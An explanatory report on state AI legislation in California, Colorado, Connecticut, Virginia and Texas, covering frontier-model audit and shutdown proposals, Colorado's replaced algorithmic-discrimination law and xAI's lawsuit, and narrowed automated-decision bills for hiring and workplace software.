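| Reasonable care and a ban on unreasonably risky releases | None of the three frontier laws | State baseline standards, but no explicit release ban |
| CalCompute | California consortium to design it, if funded | Money from a surcharge on companies' audit fees |

Some proposals are stricter than SB 1047. They would let the state itself order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to act, whereas under SB 1047 the attorney general would have had to ask a court for an order against a dangerous model. Even so, an order to a developer would not affect copies of a model that other people had already downloaded.

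Two proposals concern the use of AI to develop more powerful AI, which SB 1047 did not single out. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. The state would also have a reserve power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human input. AI Special Session's *Newsom*, from the website of a campaign for faster action, quotes the report: "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants legislators to impose one now, arguing that it may be too late by the time the danger is clear.

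The most important change is who would write the standards. Under SB 53, companies decide what their frameworks promise. In his September order, Newsom asked about verification against standards that an independent verification organization found adequate. Under the November recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for "all AI companies", drawing on national and international ones. It is unclear whether "all" is meant literally, since several of the specific duties are for developers of large systems. If legislators adopted strict standards, an audit could test whether a company was doing enough, but under weak ones it would be much like the Illinois audit, with the state's endorsement added.

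The duty of reasonable care and the release ban have not returned in their old form. The governor's summary and CalMatters' list don't mention either one. They also omit liability to injured people and SB 1047's identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. A baseline standard could have some of the same effect as a release ban if the state made companies meet it before release, but so far that is only a possibility.

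The recommendations are not binding, but legislators can introduce new bills when they return on December 7, 2026. Newsom had suggested a special session on AI safety before he issued the order, and the campaign wants him to call one before he leaves office. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to work quickly with the legislature to enact two of the proposals, "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but did not include mandatory audits. Anthropic welcomed the report for advancing the discussion of independent evaluation.

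### Whether anyone can do the audits

The most practical objection to compulsory audits is the shortage of auditors. Latham & Watkins, which advises AI companies, expects few firms to qualify in Illinois at first. Accountants and compliance consultants may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or depend too much on the companies. The firm suggests that cybersecurity auditors could eventually learn the work, and it tells its clients to start looking for an auditor now.

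The NYU center replied that the delay until 2028 gives everyone time to prepare and that the requirement itself will create demand for auditors. Both points are reasonable, and a handful of competent firms might be enough, because the law covers only frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But California's Assembly committee thought in 2025 that the profession would need until 2030, and Illinois allowed about 18 months from signing. California's registry work is due only a month before Illinois's audits begin, too late to help most developers choose their first auditor.

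Auditors also need methods. Illinois requires audits to follow generally accepted standards, a phrase borrowed from financial auditing, but frontier AI safety has no such standards. The NYU center suggested that the state's emergency agency publish nonbinding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. Without such guidance, two auditors could examine the same company at very different depths and both claim to have complied.

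Time is less likely to solve the problem of auditor independence. Illinois bans paying auditors based on the result, but a developer can still choose a more lenient auditor the next year. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them. Even an honest auditor may respond by phrasing a finding more gently or giving the company the benefit of the doubt.

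The November report suggests that the state could license auditors, revoking the licenses of those who lacked independence or expertise, and could consider assigning evaluations itself. Assignment addresses the independence problem more directly, because auditors have less reason to please a company that doesn't choose them, but it would also make the state responsible for matching scarce experts to complicated jobs. Newsom's idea of stationing assessors inside the labs involves a similar trade-off, since they would see much more than an annual visitor but would work every day beside the people they were judging.

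Cost should matter less for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins thinks developers that already comply in California and New York will need no significant new spending for more than a year. The Illinois penalties are a bigger weakness. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a second, which is low for a developer earning billions. If an audit cost $2 million, a company might save money by skipping it the first time, though it might still pay for the audit to avoid bad publicity.

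Companies might also have to pay for several similar audits if more states require them. Illinois partly addresses this by letting a developer follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state agency finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. Trump created a voluntary government review of new frontier models in June 2026, but it falls well short of the Illinois requirements. Unless Washington requires audits or California accepts reports written for Illinois, the largest developers may pay different auditors to check much of the same work.

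## Why was Colorado's AI law replaced before it took effect?

Colorado's law covered how businesses use AI to make decisions about people, whereas the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train the most powerful models. Colorado's approach was closer to the kind of law Newsom described when he vetoed SB 1047. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024, so Colorado got further with a broad AI bill than California did. But legislators postponed the law once and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower one less than seven weeks before it was due to take effect.

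### What the 2024 law required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of traits such as race, age, sex or disability. The law covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people's jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services.

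Developers, who built or substantially modified such a system, and deployers, who used one, both had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. An employer that screened job applicants with purchased software was a deployer. SB 1047 had applied the same standard to catastrophic harm, but under Colorado's act a company could largely protect itself by meeting a list of requirements. According to Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a developer that met them had a rebuttable presumption in its favor, so the attorney general would have had to prove that it had still failed to take reasonable care.

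Deployers had four main duties besides reasonable care:

- run a risk-management program, and review each system every year for discrimination
- complete an impact assessment of each system every year, and within 90 days of a substantial change
- notify people that a system would help decide their case, and offer an explanation, a chance to correct data and an appeal if the decision went against them
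- tell the attorney general within 90 days of discovering that a system had caused algorithmic discrimination

An impact assessment had to cover the system's purpose, its risks of discrimination and what the company had done about them, its inputs and outputs, how its performance was measured, and how it was monitored after launch. Developers had to give deployers the information they needed for these assessments, publish a summary of their high-risk systems, and warn the attorney general if one had probably caused discrimination. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees could skip the risk management program and the assessments if they used a system as its developer intended and didn't train it on their own data. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

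### A law its own officials wanted to change

The bill passed the House 41 to 22 and the Senate 28 to 7 (The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*). Industry groups, including the Consumer Technology Association, urged Governor Polis to reject it. He signed it on May 17, 2024, but told legislators in a letter that he was signing "with reservations" and asked them and industry leaders to "fine tune the provisions" before the law took effect (Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024)).

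Polis worried about driving away AI companies. He also objected that the act regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, whereas discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct. This overstates the difference, because American employment law has for decades restricted hiring practices that exclude protected groups without good reason, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Colorado's definition of discrimination also covered only treatment or impact that was already unlawful. The new part of the act was the duty to look for discrimination before anyone complained, which would also have cost businesses the most.

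Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the act, had doubts too. He and Polis warned that a "state-by-state patchwork of regulation" would make it hard to build a strong technology sector, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In June 2024 the bill's main sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, joined them in a public letter promising to revise the act. The letter came within a month of the signing and gave companies little reason to start complying.

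Agreeing on the revisions was much harder. In December 2024 BSA, the software industry's trade association, proposed edits to the whole text in *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), but legislators could not agree on amendments in their 2025 session. Polis called a special session that August and supported a postponement. Legislators could agree to change only the start date. They moved it from February 1 to June 30, 2026, to allow more time for revisions, StateScoop reported.

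### The governor's working group

In October 2025 Polis created the Colorado AI Policy Work Group. Its members negotiated for the interests the law affected, whereas academics had led the California panel. On March 17, 2026, the group released a proposed statute, which Boudjalis, in *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*, calls the KILO draft. The draft dropped most of the duties to manage risk but kept the ones a rejected applicant or borrower would see: advance notice, an explanation in plain language and review by a person. Businesses would also have to keep records. The group proposed a start date of January 1, 2027.

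The negotiators had a deadline that California's panel lacked. If they failed, the 2024 act would take effect on June 30, imposing duties businesses had opposed from the beginning. Consumer advocates probably also had a reason to settle, since legislators had already postponed the act once and could easily do so again.

### xAI's lawsuit

Three weeks after the group published its draft, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* describes six constitutional claims under the First Amendment, the Commerce Clause, and the Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses. In its complaint, xAI (2026) wrote that the act would "embed the State's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". It argued that developers would have to give up seeking the truth in favor of Colorado's opinions on subjects such as racial justice. It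 also objected that the definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", and said this exemption wrote discrimination into the law.

The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side on April 24, as part of the Trump administration's wider campaign against state AI laws. It argued that the act pushed companies to treat people according to race and other traits. The department reasoned that a company required to watch its system's results for disparities would adjust the system until they disappeared, even though no court had found them unlawful.

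xAI read the exception too broadly. It covered systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and did not let an employer prefer some applicants in the pool over others. The Justice Department had a better point. The act concerned only unlawful disparities, but a company would have had to guess in advance which ones a court would call unlawful, and a cautious company might well have evened out all of them. No court has ruled on either argument.

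xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser all asked the court for a pause on the day the department joined the case, and Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted it on April 27. His order bars Weiser from investigating or penalizing any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. The injunction would temporarily ban enforcement. xAI doesn't have to request it until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules.

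The order also covers any replacement that legislators enacted in the same session, so the parties evidently expected one. That makes it hard to credit the lawsuit with the change, especially since the working group had published its draft before xAI sued and Polis had been asking for revisions for almost two years. If anything, the pause removed the pressure of the June 30 date. Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original act that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

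### From the draft to the new law

Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on May 1. It passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14 (FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026)). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* noted its broad bipartisan support. Seven Republican senators were among its sponsors, whereas every sponsor of the 2024 act was a Democrat. Rodriguez was the lead Senate sponsor of both bills. Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, the 2024 act's two lead House sponsors, co-sponsored the replacement.

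The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) is a successor law. The official summary of the bill as introduced describes it as a repeal and reenactment of the 2024 provisions.

The law firm Proskauer saw "some resemblance" between the bill and the working group's draft, which seems to understate the similarity. A Mondaq comparison of the draft with the 2024 act describes a single combined notice for lenders already bound by federal credit laws, special arrangements for schools under the federal student privacy law, three years of record-keeping, and attorney general rules to adapt notices to different kinds of decision. The signed act includes all of these, as well as the group's proposed start date. Legislators did not restore the duty of care or the impact assessments.

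California's panel had a much looser connection to the law that followed, because it took no position on any bill and Wiener could choose which of its recommendations to use. Colorado's group took about five months, and legislators then passed a bill based on its text in only eight days, because the people likely to fight over the bill had already argued it out in the group. Colorado Senate Democrats later cited the group as a model for other disputes, though their own leader had sponsored the bill.

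Scholars can look at evidence from other industries and raise ideas that no lobby wants, but a governor or legislature can ignore them. Negotiators can deliver votes, but only for what their side will accept, so they are likely to drop any duty that one side strongly resists, such as a yearly search for discrimination, early in the talks. Colorado's group also had an existing statute to negotiate over, whereas California's panel started after a veto, when the alternative to agreement was no law. A governor who wanted to copy Colorado's method would therefore first need a law that businesses feared.

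### The two laws side by side

The new act regulates automated decision-making technology, meaning software that processes personal data to produce scores, rankings, recommendations or other output used in decisions about people. The act applies only if the output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in it | Those whose output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
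| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | No rule |
| Risk-management program and impact assessments | Most deployers | No rule |
| Notice before the decision | Given to the person, with the system's purpose | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role, types and sources of data | The decision and the system's role within 30 days; types and sources of data on request |
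| Correcting data | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No rule |
| Small businesses | Partial exemption below 50 employees | No exemption |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only; until 2030, usually 60 days to fix a violation first |

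Legislators also dropped legal services from the list of covered decisions and added accommodations for particular industries. Insurers that follow the state's separate rules on algorithms automatically comply in their insurance business. Hospitals and other organizations covered by the federal health privacy law are mostly exempt, except in hiring. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that protections like these were missing or underdeveloped in the 2024 act.

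The replacement covers small businesses more broadly than the original did. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for a privacy professionals' association, points out that it applies to organizations of any size and also covers nonprofits. A 20-person company that screens applicants with software has to give the same notices as a large one.

The new act also addresses liability for discrimination, which the old one left to other laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as signed, confirms that people can sue both developers and deployers under the state's existing discrimination laws, and it requires courts to divide liability between them according to fault. A developer is responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or agreed to. The act also voids contract clauses that shift the cost of a company's own discrimination onto the other party, much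 as SB 1047 would have done with similar clauses. Neither Colorado law gave people a new right to sue.

### One rejected applicant under both laws

A Denver warehouse company with 200 employees uses software to score résumés from 0 to 100, and its recruiter reads only those that score above 70. The software misreads the dates on one résumé, credits the applicant with two years of experience instead of seven, and gives her a 58. The company rejects her on March 1, 2027. Both the original law and its replacement would cover the software, because the score determined whether the recruiter read her résumé.

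Under the 2024 act, the company would have had to tell her that it used such a system, what the system was for and what kind of decision it would help make. Under the new law, a prominent link near the application form is enough if it discloses that the company uses the technology and explains how to find out more.

The 2024 act would have entitled her to the principal reasons for the rejection, including how much the software had contributed, and to the types and sources of the data. If the company had written that she lacked experience, she would have had a good chance of spotting the mistake. The new act requires the company to write to her by March 31, an improvement on the old one, which set no number of days. But the company has to describe only the decision and the software's role in it, so she may learn that the software screened her out without learning why. She can then ask for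 the name of the software and its developer, and for the types and sources of data it used, and she can get instructions for requesting and correcting her own data. She can probably still find the error, but it takes several steps, and many applicants will stop before the end.

Both laws would let the applicant correct the dates. The new act does not let her demand a correction to the score, so the new dates matter only if somebody reconsiders her application.

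The replacement law defines human review more carefully than the 2024 act did, but gives employers more room to refuse it. When a rejected job applicant asks for review, the reviewer must have training and the power to change the decision, must look at primary evidence such as her résumé, and must not simply default to the score. The 2024 act required review whenever it was technically feasible, and reading one résumé always is. Under the new standard, an employer with 10,000 rejected applicants could argue that reviewing everyone who asked would not be commercially reasonable. If the employer refuses her on that ground, she can complain to the attorney general, but she can't sue under the new law.

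The two laws differ most in the records the employer has to keep. Under the 2024 act, the warehouse company would have needed a risk-management program and a current impact assessment of the software, and would have had to keep the assessments for three years after it last used the software. The new act requires the company to keep records, such as the software's version number, that show it followed the rules in her case, until at least March 1, 2030.

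That is enough to deal with a misread date, but it's much less useful if the software marks down everyone who graduated before 1995. An applicant sees only her own rejection, so she is unlikely to notice that the software disfavors older people, and the new act doesn't require anyone else to check. She could sue for age discrimination under existing law, but she would have to suspect it and find the evidence. The 2024 act would have required her employer to look for the pattern and report it to the attorney general, who could also have asked to see the impact assessment.

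### The fight over the rules

Legislators left some of the hardest questions to Attorney General Phil Weiser, who must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. They also let him define "materially influence" through presumptions and examples. The act gives his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work will take less than half of one full-time employee's time.

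The Colorado Attorney General's office published draft rules on August 11 (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reported that the draft extended duties to "midstream" developers, which stand between a system's original maker and the business that uses it. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, thought the draft went well beyond the statute in specifying what employers must tell rejected applicants and who is qualified to conduct a review. The office also asked the public to choose between two tests of material influence. Fisher Phillips said the choice would determine whether the law covered some of the most common recruiting tools.

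The US Chamber of Commerce preferred the narrower test in its September letter, *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026). Weiser's office issued a revised draft on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber welcomed some of the changes but still wanted a narrower presumption about which tools influence a decision. It also asked for twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. The Chamber replied that such a statement isn't binding and that the office had not defined the phrase. Its first objection is reasonable, since Weiser's term ends in January 2027 and his successor may have other priorities. Technology and banking groups made similar requests, according to Law360's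 *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

Consumer advocates want the rules to be stronger. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay filed joint comments, and an EPIC lawyer testified at the public hearing on October 26. The working group's compromise settled which duties would be in the statute, but not how many businesses would have them. That could matter just as much to the warehouse applicant, who will have none of the new rights if the final rules leave résumé-ranking software outside the definition.

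### Who can enforce the new law

The lawsuit is still open, although by mid-November the only filing since April had been a lawyer's withdrawal. xAI will probably have to rewrite its complaint because its main targets, the duty of care, the definition of algorithmic discrimination and the exception for diversity, are no longer in the law. The law still requires notices, which xAI could argue are compelled speech, but courts are more willing to uphold disclosures that are factual and uncontroversial, as California's panel noted.

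The April order matters more in the short run. If Weiser adopts the final rules on December 15, 2026, xAI has until January 12, 2027, to ask for an injunction, and the court might take months to rule. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the lawsuit could delay the new act. The order doesn't change the start date, so companies must still give the notices from January 1. But it shields them from enforcement for any violation up to 14 days after the ruling, and its wording doesn't limit that protection to xAI. Since only the attorney general can enforce the act, businesses may get much of the grace period the Chamber asked for, at least until the court rules.

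## What became of broad bills on automated decisions in Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and California?

Colorado was the only state to enact a general law against discrimination by automated decision tools. Legislators in Connecticut, Virginia, Texas and California wrote similar bills, but none of the four states enacted its broad bill. Under these bills, companies that built or used software to help decide who got a job, a loan or a home would have had to check it for bias and take steps to prevent discrimination. Part of the design came from AB 331, a 2023 California bill that Zweifel-Keegan called the common ancestor of several later ones.

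Sponsors who tried again could narrow a bill in two ways. They could limit it to one use, such as hiring or firing, and keep a substantive duty, or they could keep its scope and reduce the duty, usually to giving notice. Colorado took the second approach in 2026. Its law still covers most of the decisions its first act covered, but companies no longer have to look for discrimination.

| State | Broad bill | How it failed | What followed | Narrowed by |
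|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | SB 2 (2024 and 2025) | Passed the Senate twice; no House vote after veto threats | SB 5 (2026) | Use and duty |
| Virginia | HB 2094 (2025) | Vetoed | A system for recognizing outside assessors | Neither |
| Texas | HB 1709 (filed 2024) | Replaced by its own sponsor | HB 149 (2025) | Duty |
| California | AB 2930 (2024) and AB 1018 (2025–26) | No final Senate vote | SB 947 (2026), by way of the vetoed SB 7 | Use |

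### Connecticut

Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, easily passed his first AI law in 2023, which covered only the state government's own use of AI. SB 2 would have extended the rules to businesses. The original 2025 version would have required companies to disclose their use of AI, assess its impact every year and act against algorithmic discrimination, according to the news site CT Mirror. The Senate passed versions in 2024 and 2025, but both times Governor Ned Lamont, also a Democrat, threatened a veto, and House Speaker Matt Ritter declined to call a vote.

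Governor Lamont feared that the bill would drive technology companies away. His chief innovation officer, Dan O'Keefe, said it was "too early" and that a state with 1 percent of the US population should not be among the first few to regulate. In 2025 the sponsors weakened the impact assessments and the discrimination duties at the last minute, but this did not win Lamont over.

In the same session in which Connecticut refused to make companies check their automated decision tools, it passed a privacy law, SB 1295, that gave individuals rights over automated decisions. Consumers can opt out of automated systems that use their personal data for significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and insurance. They can also question a decision and, in housing cases, correct the data before the company reconsiders.

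Maroney succeeded in 2026 with SB 5, which passed the Senate 32 to 4 on April 21 and the House 131 to 17 on May 1. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) gives May 27 as the date Lamont signed it, though the governor's office announced the signing on June 2.

The politics had also changed. Lamont wanted his own bills on children's use of social media and chatbots, and on a "regulatory sandbox" in which companies can test products under lighter rules. Legislators folded parts of them into SB 5, so a veto would have blocked those parts too. CT Mirror took the merger as a sign that Lamont would now let his legislation pass or fail with Maroney's. O'Keefe's argument about being too early was also much weaker, at least for chatbots, because eight other states had laws on companion chatbots by the time Lamont signed. Several House Republicans said the new text had settled their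 worries about small businesses. Another, Bill Buckbee, was not persuaded. He called the rules for children "theater" and said he had used AI to write his questions for the debate.

SB 5 covers far more subjects than SB 2 did but requires much less on automated decisions. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) limits its rules on automated decisions to employment. From October 1, 2027, an employer whose software is a substantial factor in hiring, promoting, disciplining or firing someone must give that person written notice before the decision. The notice must name the product and its purpose, list the kinds and sources of personal data it uses, and describe how the software will assess that data. Colorado now requires less before a decision, since a public notice is enough there. But Connecticut's new employment rules include no right to an explanation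 afterwards or to a human review.

SB 5 doesn't require employers to audit their automated tools for bias. *SB 5 in Five*, a guide from the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a privacy research group, describes how the act addresses testing instead. Using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination complaint, and the state's human rights commission and the courts may consider whether the employer tested for bias. FPF thinks this strongly encourages testing. It may also discourage some employers from testing, because the commission can look at the results and at what the employer did about them. An employer that finds a problem and doesn't fix it has created evidence against itself, which is worse than missing out on credit for testing.

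Only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. He may offer 60 days to fix a violation, but only for violations through the end of 2027, so this option covers the rules' first three months.

The rest of SB 5 has little to do with SB 2:

- Operators of AI companions, chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user, need a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. Where users could mistake the chatbot for a person, operators must also remind adults every three hours, and minors every hour, that it is not one, or display a permanent notice.
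- Generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users must embed data that identifies synthetic media and is hard to remove.
- Employers that file notices of mass layoffs must tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI.
- Frontier developers may not have policies that allow retaliation against safety staff who report catastrophic risks.

The whistleblower section borrows definitions from California's SB 53 but leaves out its rules on safety frameworks and incident reports. It is slightly broader in one respect, because it also protects staff whose job is to prevent thefts of model weights that cause only property damage. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is trivial for the companies it covers, but the attorney general can also ask for a court order.

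### Virginia

HB 2094, by Delegate Michelle Maldonado, a Democrat, closely followed Colorado's 2024 act. It included the same duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, required impact assessments, notices, explanations and appeals, and left enforcement to the attorney general.

The bill passed both chambers narrowly, and Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it on March 24, 2025. In his veto message he argued that it would cost Virginia jobs and investment, that a rigid framework could not keep up with a fast-moving industry, and that the burden would fall hardest on small firms without compliance departments. He also said existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data use already protected consumers. But those laws did not require companies to look for discrimination before anyone complained, a weakness this argument shares with Governor Polis's complaint about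 Colorado's act. Democrats were far short of the two-thirds they needed in each chamber to override the veto.

HB 2094's duties do not seem to have come back in any form, even though Abigail Spanberger, a Democrat like the bill's sponsor, succeeded Youngkin as governor in January 2026. Virginia has since joined the states that recognize independent AI assessors, according to WilmerHale, but that system concerns who may check an AI system, not how businesses treat the people they make decisions about. FPF listed laws from California, Colorado and New York City, but none from Virginia, as sources for Connecticut's hiring rules.

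### Texas

Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican, filed Texas's HB 1709 in December 2024. The bill was in some ways broader than Colorado's act. It would have required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and regular impact assessments, banned certain uses of AI, such as manipulating people into harming themselves, and created a state AI council and a regulatory sandbox. Technology companies and conservative policy groups objected to the compliance duties, and Capriglione did not take the bill to a vote. In March 2025 he filed a replacement, HB 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June. It has been in force since January 1, 2026.

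HB 149 kept the banned uses, the council and the sandbox. It replaced the duty of care and the impact assessments with a ban on developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. Under the act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse result for one group, does not prove intent on its own.

An employer's résumé software might mark down everyone who took a career break, and so reject far more women than men, though nobody planned it. HB 1709 would have required the employer to look for such a pattern and deal with it, but the employer would not violate HB 149 because it did not intend to discriminate. Federal employment law may still apply, but only if somebody notices the pattern and brings a case. HB 149 also makes it safer for the employer not to know about the pattern, since a company that learned of it and kept the software for that reason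 would be much closer to intentional discrimination. The law partly offsets this with a defense for companies that find and fix violations through their own testing.

Texas therefore narrowed what its law requires rather than which uses it covers, since the ban applies to every industry with a few exceptions. The attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation. If the company could have fixed it but didn't, the fine is $10,000 to $12,000 per violation. If the violation can't be fixed, the fine is $80,000 to $200,000. Even the lower range is far above Connecticut's $1,000 maximum for frontier developers. The high fines matter less, though, because the state has to prove intent.

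### California's general bills

California Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat, has tried longest to pass a broad bill. Her AB 2930 would have required developers and deployers to assess the impact of automated tools used in important decisions, and given people the right to know about a tool, opt out of it and get an explanation (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 2930*, 2024). Until August 15, 2024, it covered ten areas, from employment and housing to criminal justice and voting. Legislators then limited it to employment but kept the duties, a clear case of narrowing by use. The bill still failed when they moved it to the inactive file about 15 minutes before the legislature adjourned, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Anti-Discrimination Job Bill Dropped by California Lawmakers* (2024).

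Bauer-Kahan returned to a broad bill in 2025 with AB 1018. It would have required developers to test their systems for bias and given people the right to correct data and appeal decisions about jobs, housing, finance and school admissions. It cleared the Assembly and two Senate committees. On September 12, in the last hours of the session, she held it over for a year to negotiate with the governor's office and, as LAist reported, with more than 70 opponents. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) called the pause "not a retreat".

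The bill stayed inactive until August 21, 2026. Senators amended it a week later, and by August 30 it was ready for a final Senate vote, with one day of the session left. GovBuddy's legislative tracker, *AB 1018* (2026), still showed no vote on September 1. The two-year session had ended by then, so the bill died.

Californians have some general protection through the state's privacy agency, which has a mandate to write rules on access to, and opting out of, automated decision-making by businesses covered by state privacy law. HR Dive, a trade publication, reported that Newsom cited the agency's coming rules as a reason for vetoing a different bill, SB 7.

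### From SB 7 to SB 947

SB 7, by Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, already covered only the workplace, and its sponsors called it the "No Robo Bosses Act". Newsom vetoed it on October 13, 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) quotes most of his message. He agreed that unregulated software could harm workers, but he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools and to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input. He asked for a bill aimed at specific misuse.

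McNerney used the message almost as a drafting guide for SB 947, his 2026 bill, which dropped the advance notices and the ban on customer ratings. In other ways the new bill was tougher at first. It would have barred employers from using software that predicts workers' behavior, and one version let workers sue for damages, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies complained that the bill undid amendments McNerney had already accepted to SB 7. By the time the Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14 on August 30, it no longer included the ban on predictive software, the right to sue for damages or coverage of independent contractors. Uber and Lyft, which rely on contractors, were among the registered opponents.

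Newsom signed SB 947 on September 30, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. The table compares the text of SB 7, which he vetoed, with the signed text of SB 947. The SB 7 text comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), and the SB 947 text comes from GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026). "Deactivation" means cutting a worker off from an app.

| Clause | SB 7 (vetoed 2025) | SB 947 (signed 2026) | Change |
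|---|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees | Narrower |
| Notice before use | Written notice 30 days before the software starts; employer keeps a list of all such software | No rule | Dropped |
| Notice to job applicants | Required | No rule | Dropped |
| Breaking employment law or inferring protected traits | Banned | Banned | Kept |
| Workers who exercise legal rights | No identifying, profiling, predicting or punishing them | No "predict and take adverse action" | Narrower |
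| Collecting data for undisclosed purposes | Banned | No rule | Dropped |
| Customer ratings as the main input | Banned | Allowed | Dropped |
| Relying only on software | Banned for discipline, firing and deactivation | Banned for discipline and firing | Narrower |
| Human check when software is the main basis | Reviewer gathers other relevant information, if any | Human corroborates the decision, and may use the software's own data | Mixed |
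| If the check fails | No rule | Employer may not use the output | Stricter |
| Access to the worker's data | Copy of the last 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" | Weaker |
| Notice after the decision | Software assisted in it | Software was the main basis, and a human corroborated it | Stricter |
| Burden of proof | No rule | On the employer, once use of the software is shown | Stricter |
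| Penalty | $500 | $500 per violation | Clearer |
| Federal contractors | Broad exemption | Exemption only for aircraft, space, defense and national security | Stricter |

SB 947 is clearly the successor of SB 7, with the same author, much of the same wording and the same place in the Labor Code. It does less than SB 7 about how employers use software day to day and more about what happens when they fire somebody because of it.

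In one of the committee's examples, a company's cameras marked down delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and the drivers missed out on bonuses. If a company fires a driver over such a score, SB 947 requires a human to corroborate the decision, and the company may not use the score if the footage shows the other car cutting in. This is a better safeguard than SB 7's, which required a review but did not specify what should follow from it. But the reviewer may rely on the same data that produced the score, so someone who only rereads a log of sudden braking could confirm the mistake without seeing the other car. The June version of the bill would have required an independent investigation.

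If the driver is a contractor, SB 947 doesn't protect her, though SB 7 would have. If she loses a bonus but keeps her job, the review rule probably doesn't apply under either bill, but SB 7 would at least have required advance notice that the software could affect her pay.

The committee also cited a product that scores workplaces for their "vulnerability" to union organizing. SB 7 would have barred an employer from using software to predict whether workers would exercise their rights. The signed law bars predicting and punishing together, so on a plain reading an employer can use the prediction as long as it doesn't act against a worker because of it. Other labor law may still apply.

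Legislators also removed deactivation from the other operative clauses but mistakenly left it in the one that puts the burden of proof on the employer, which applies once someone shows that software was used in a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". An employer sued over a firing could argue that this clause doesn't cover firings, but the argument would probably lose because the rest of the clause mentions terminations.

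It is hard to say how many workers will notice a difference. Supporters cited a 2025 ResumeBuilder survey in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for decisions such as raises and layoffs, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. That would be about 12 percent of managers, but ResumeBuilder sells résumé help, and the survey included some decisions the law doesn't cover. Workers can't sue under SB 947, so enforcement depends on the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The wording on the commissioner's role also changed from "shall" enforce in SB 7 to "may".

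### Fewer people or a weaker duty

California's SB 947 protects only current employees, not job applicants. Applicants in Connecticut will get a notice, and those in Colorado will get a notice and perhaps a human review. But when software marks a California employee for dismissal, the employer must drop the score if nobody can support it. Neither Connecticut's hiring rules nor the Texas law includes such a rule. Narrowing by use covered fewer people than narrowing by duty, but it gave them a protection that can change the outcome. The laws narrowed by duty mostly give people information, except in Texas, where the law doesn't require it.

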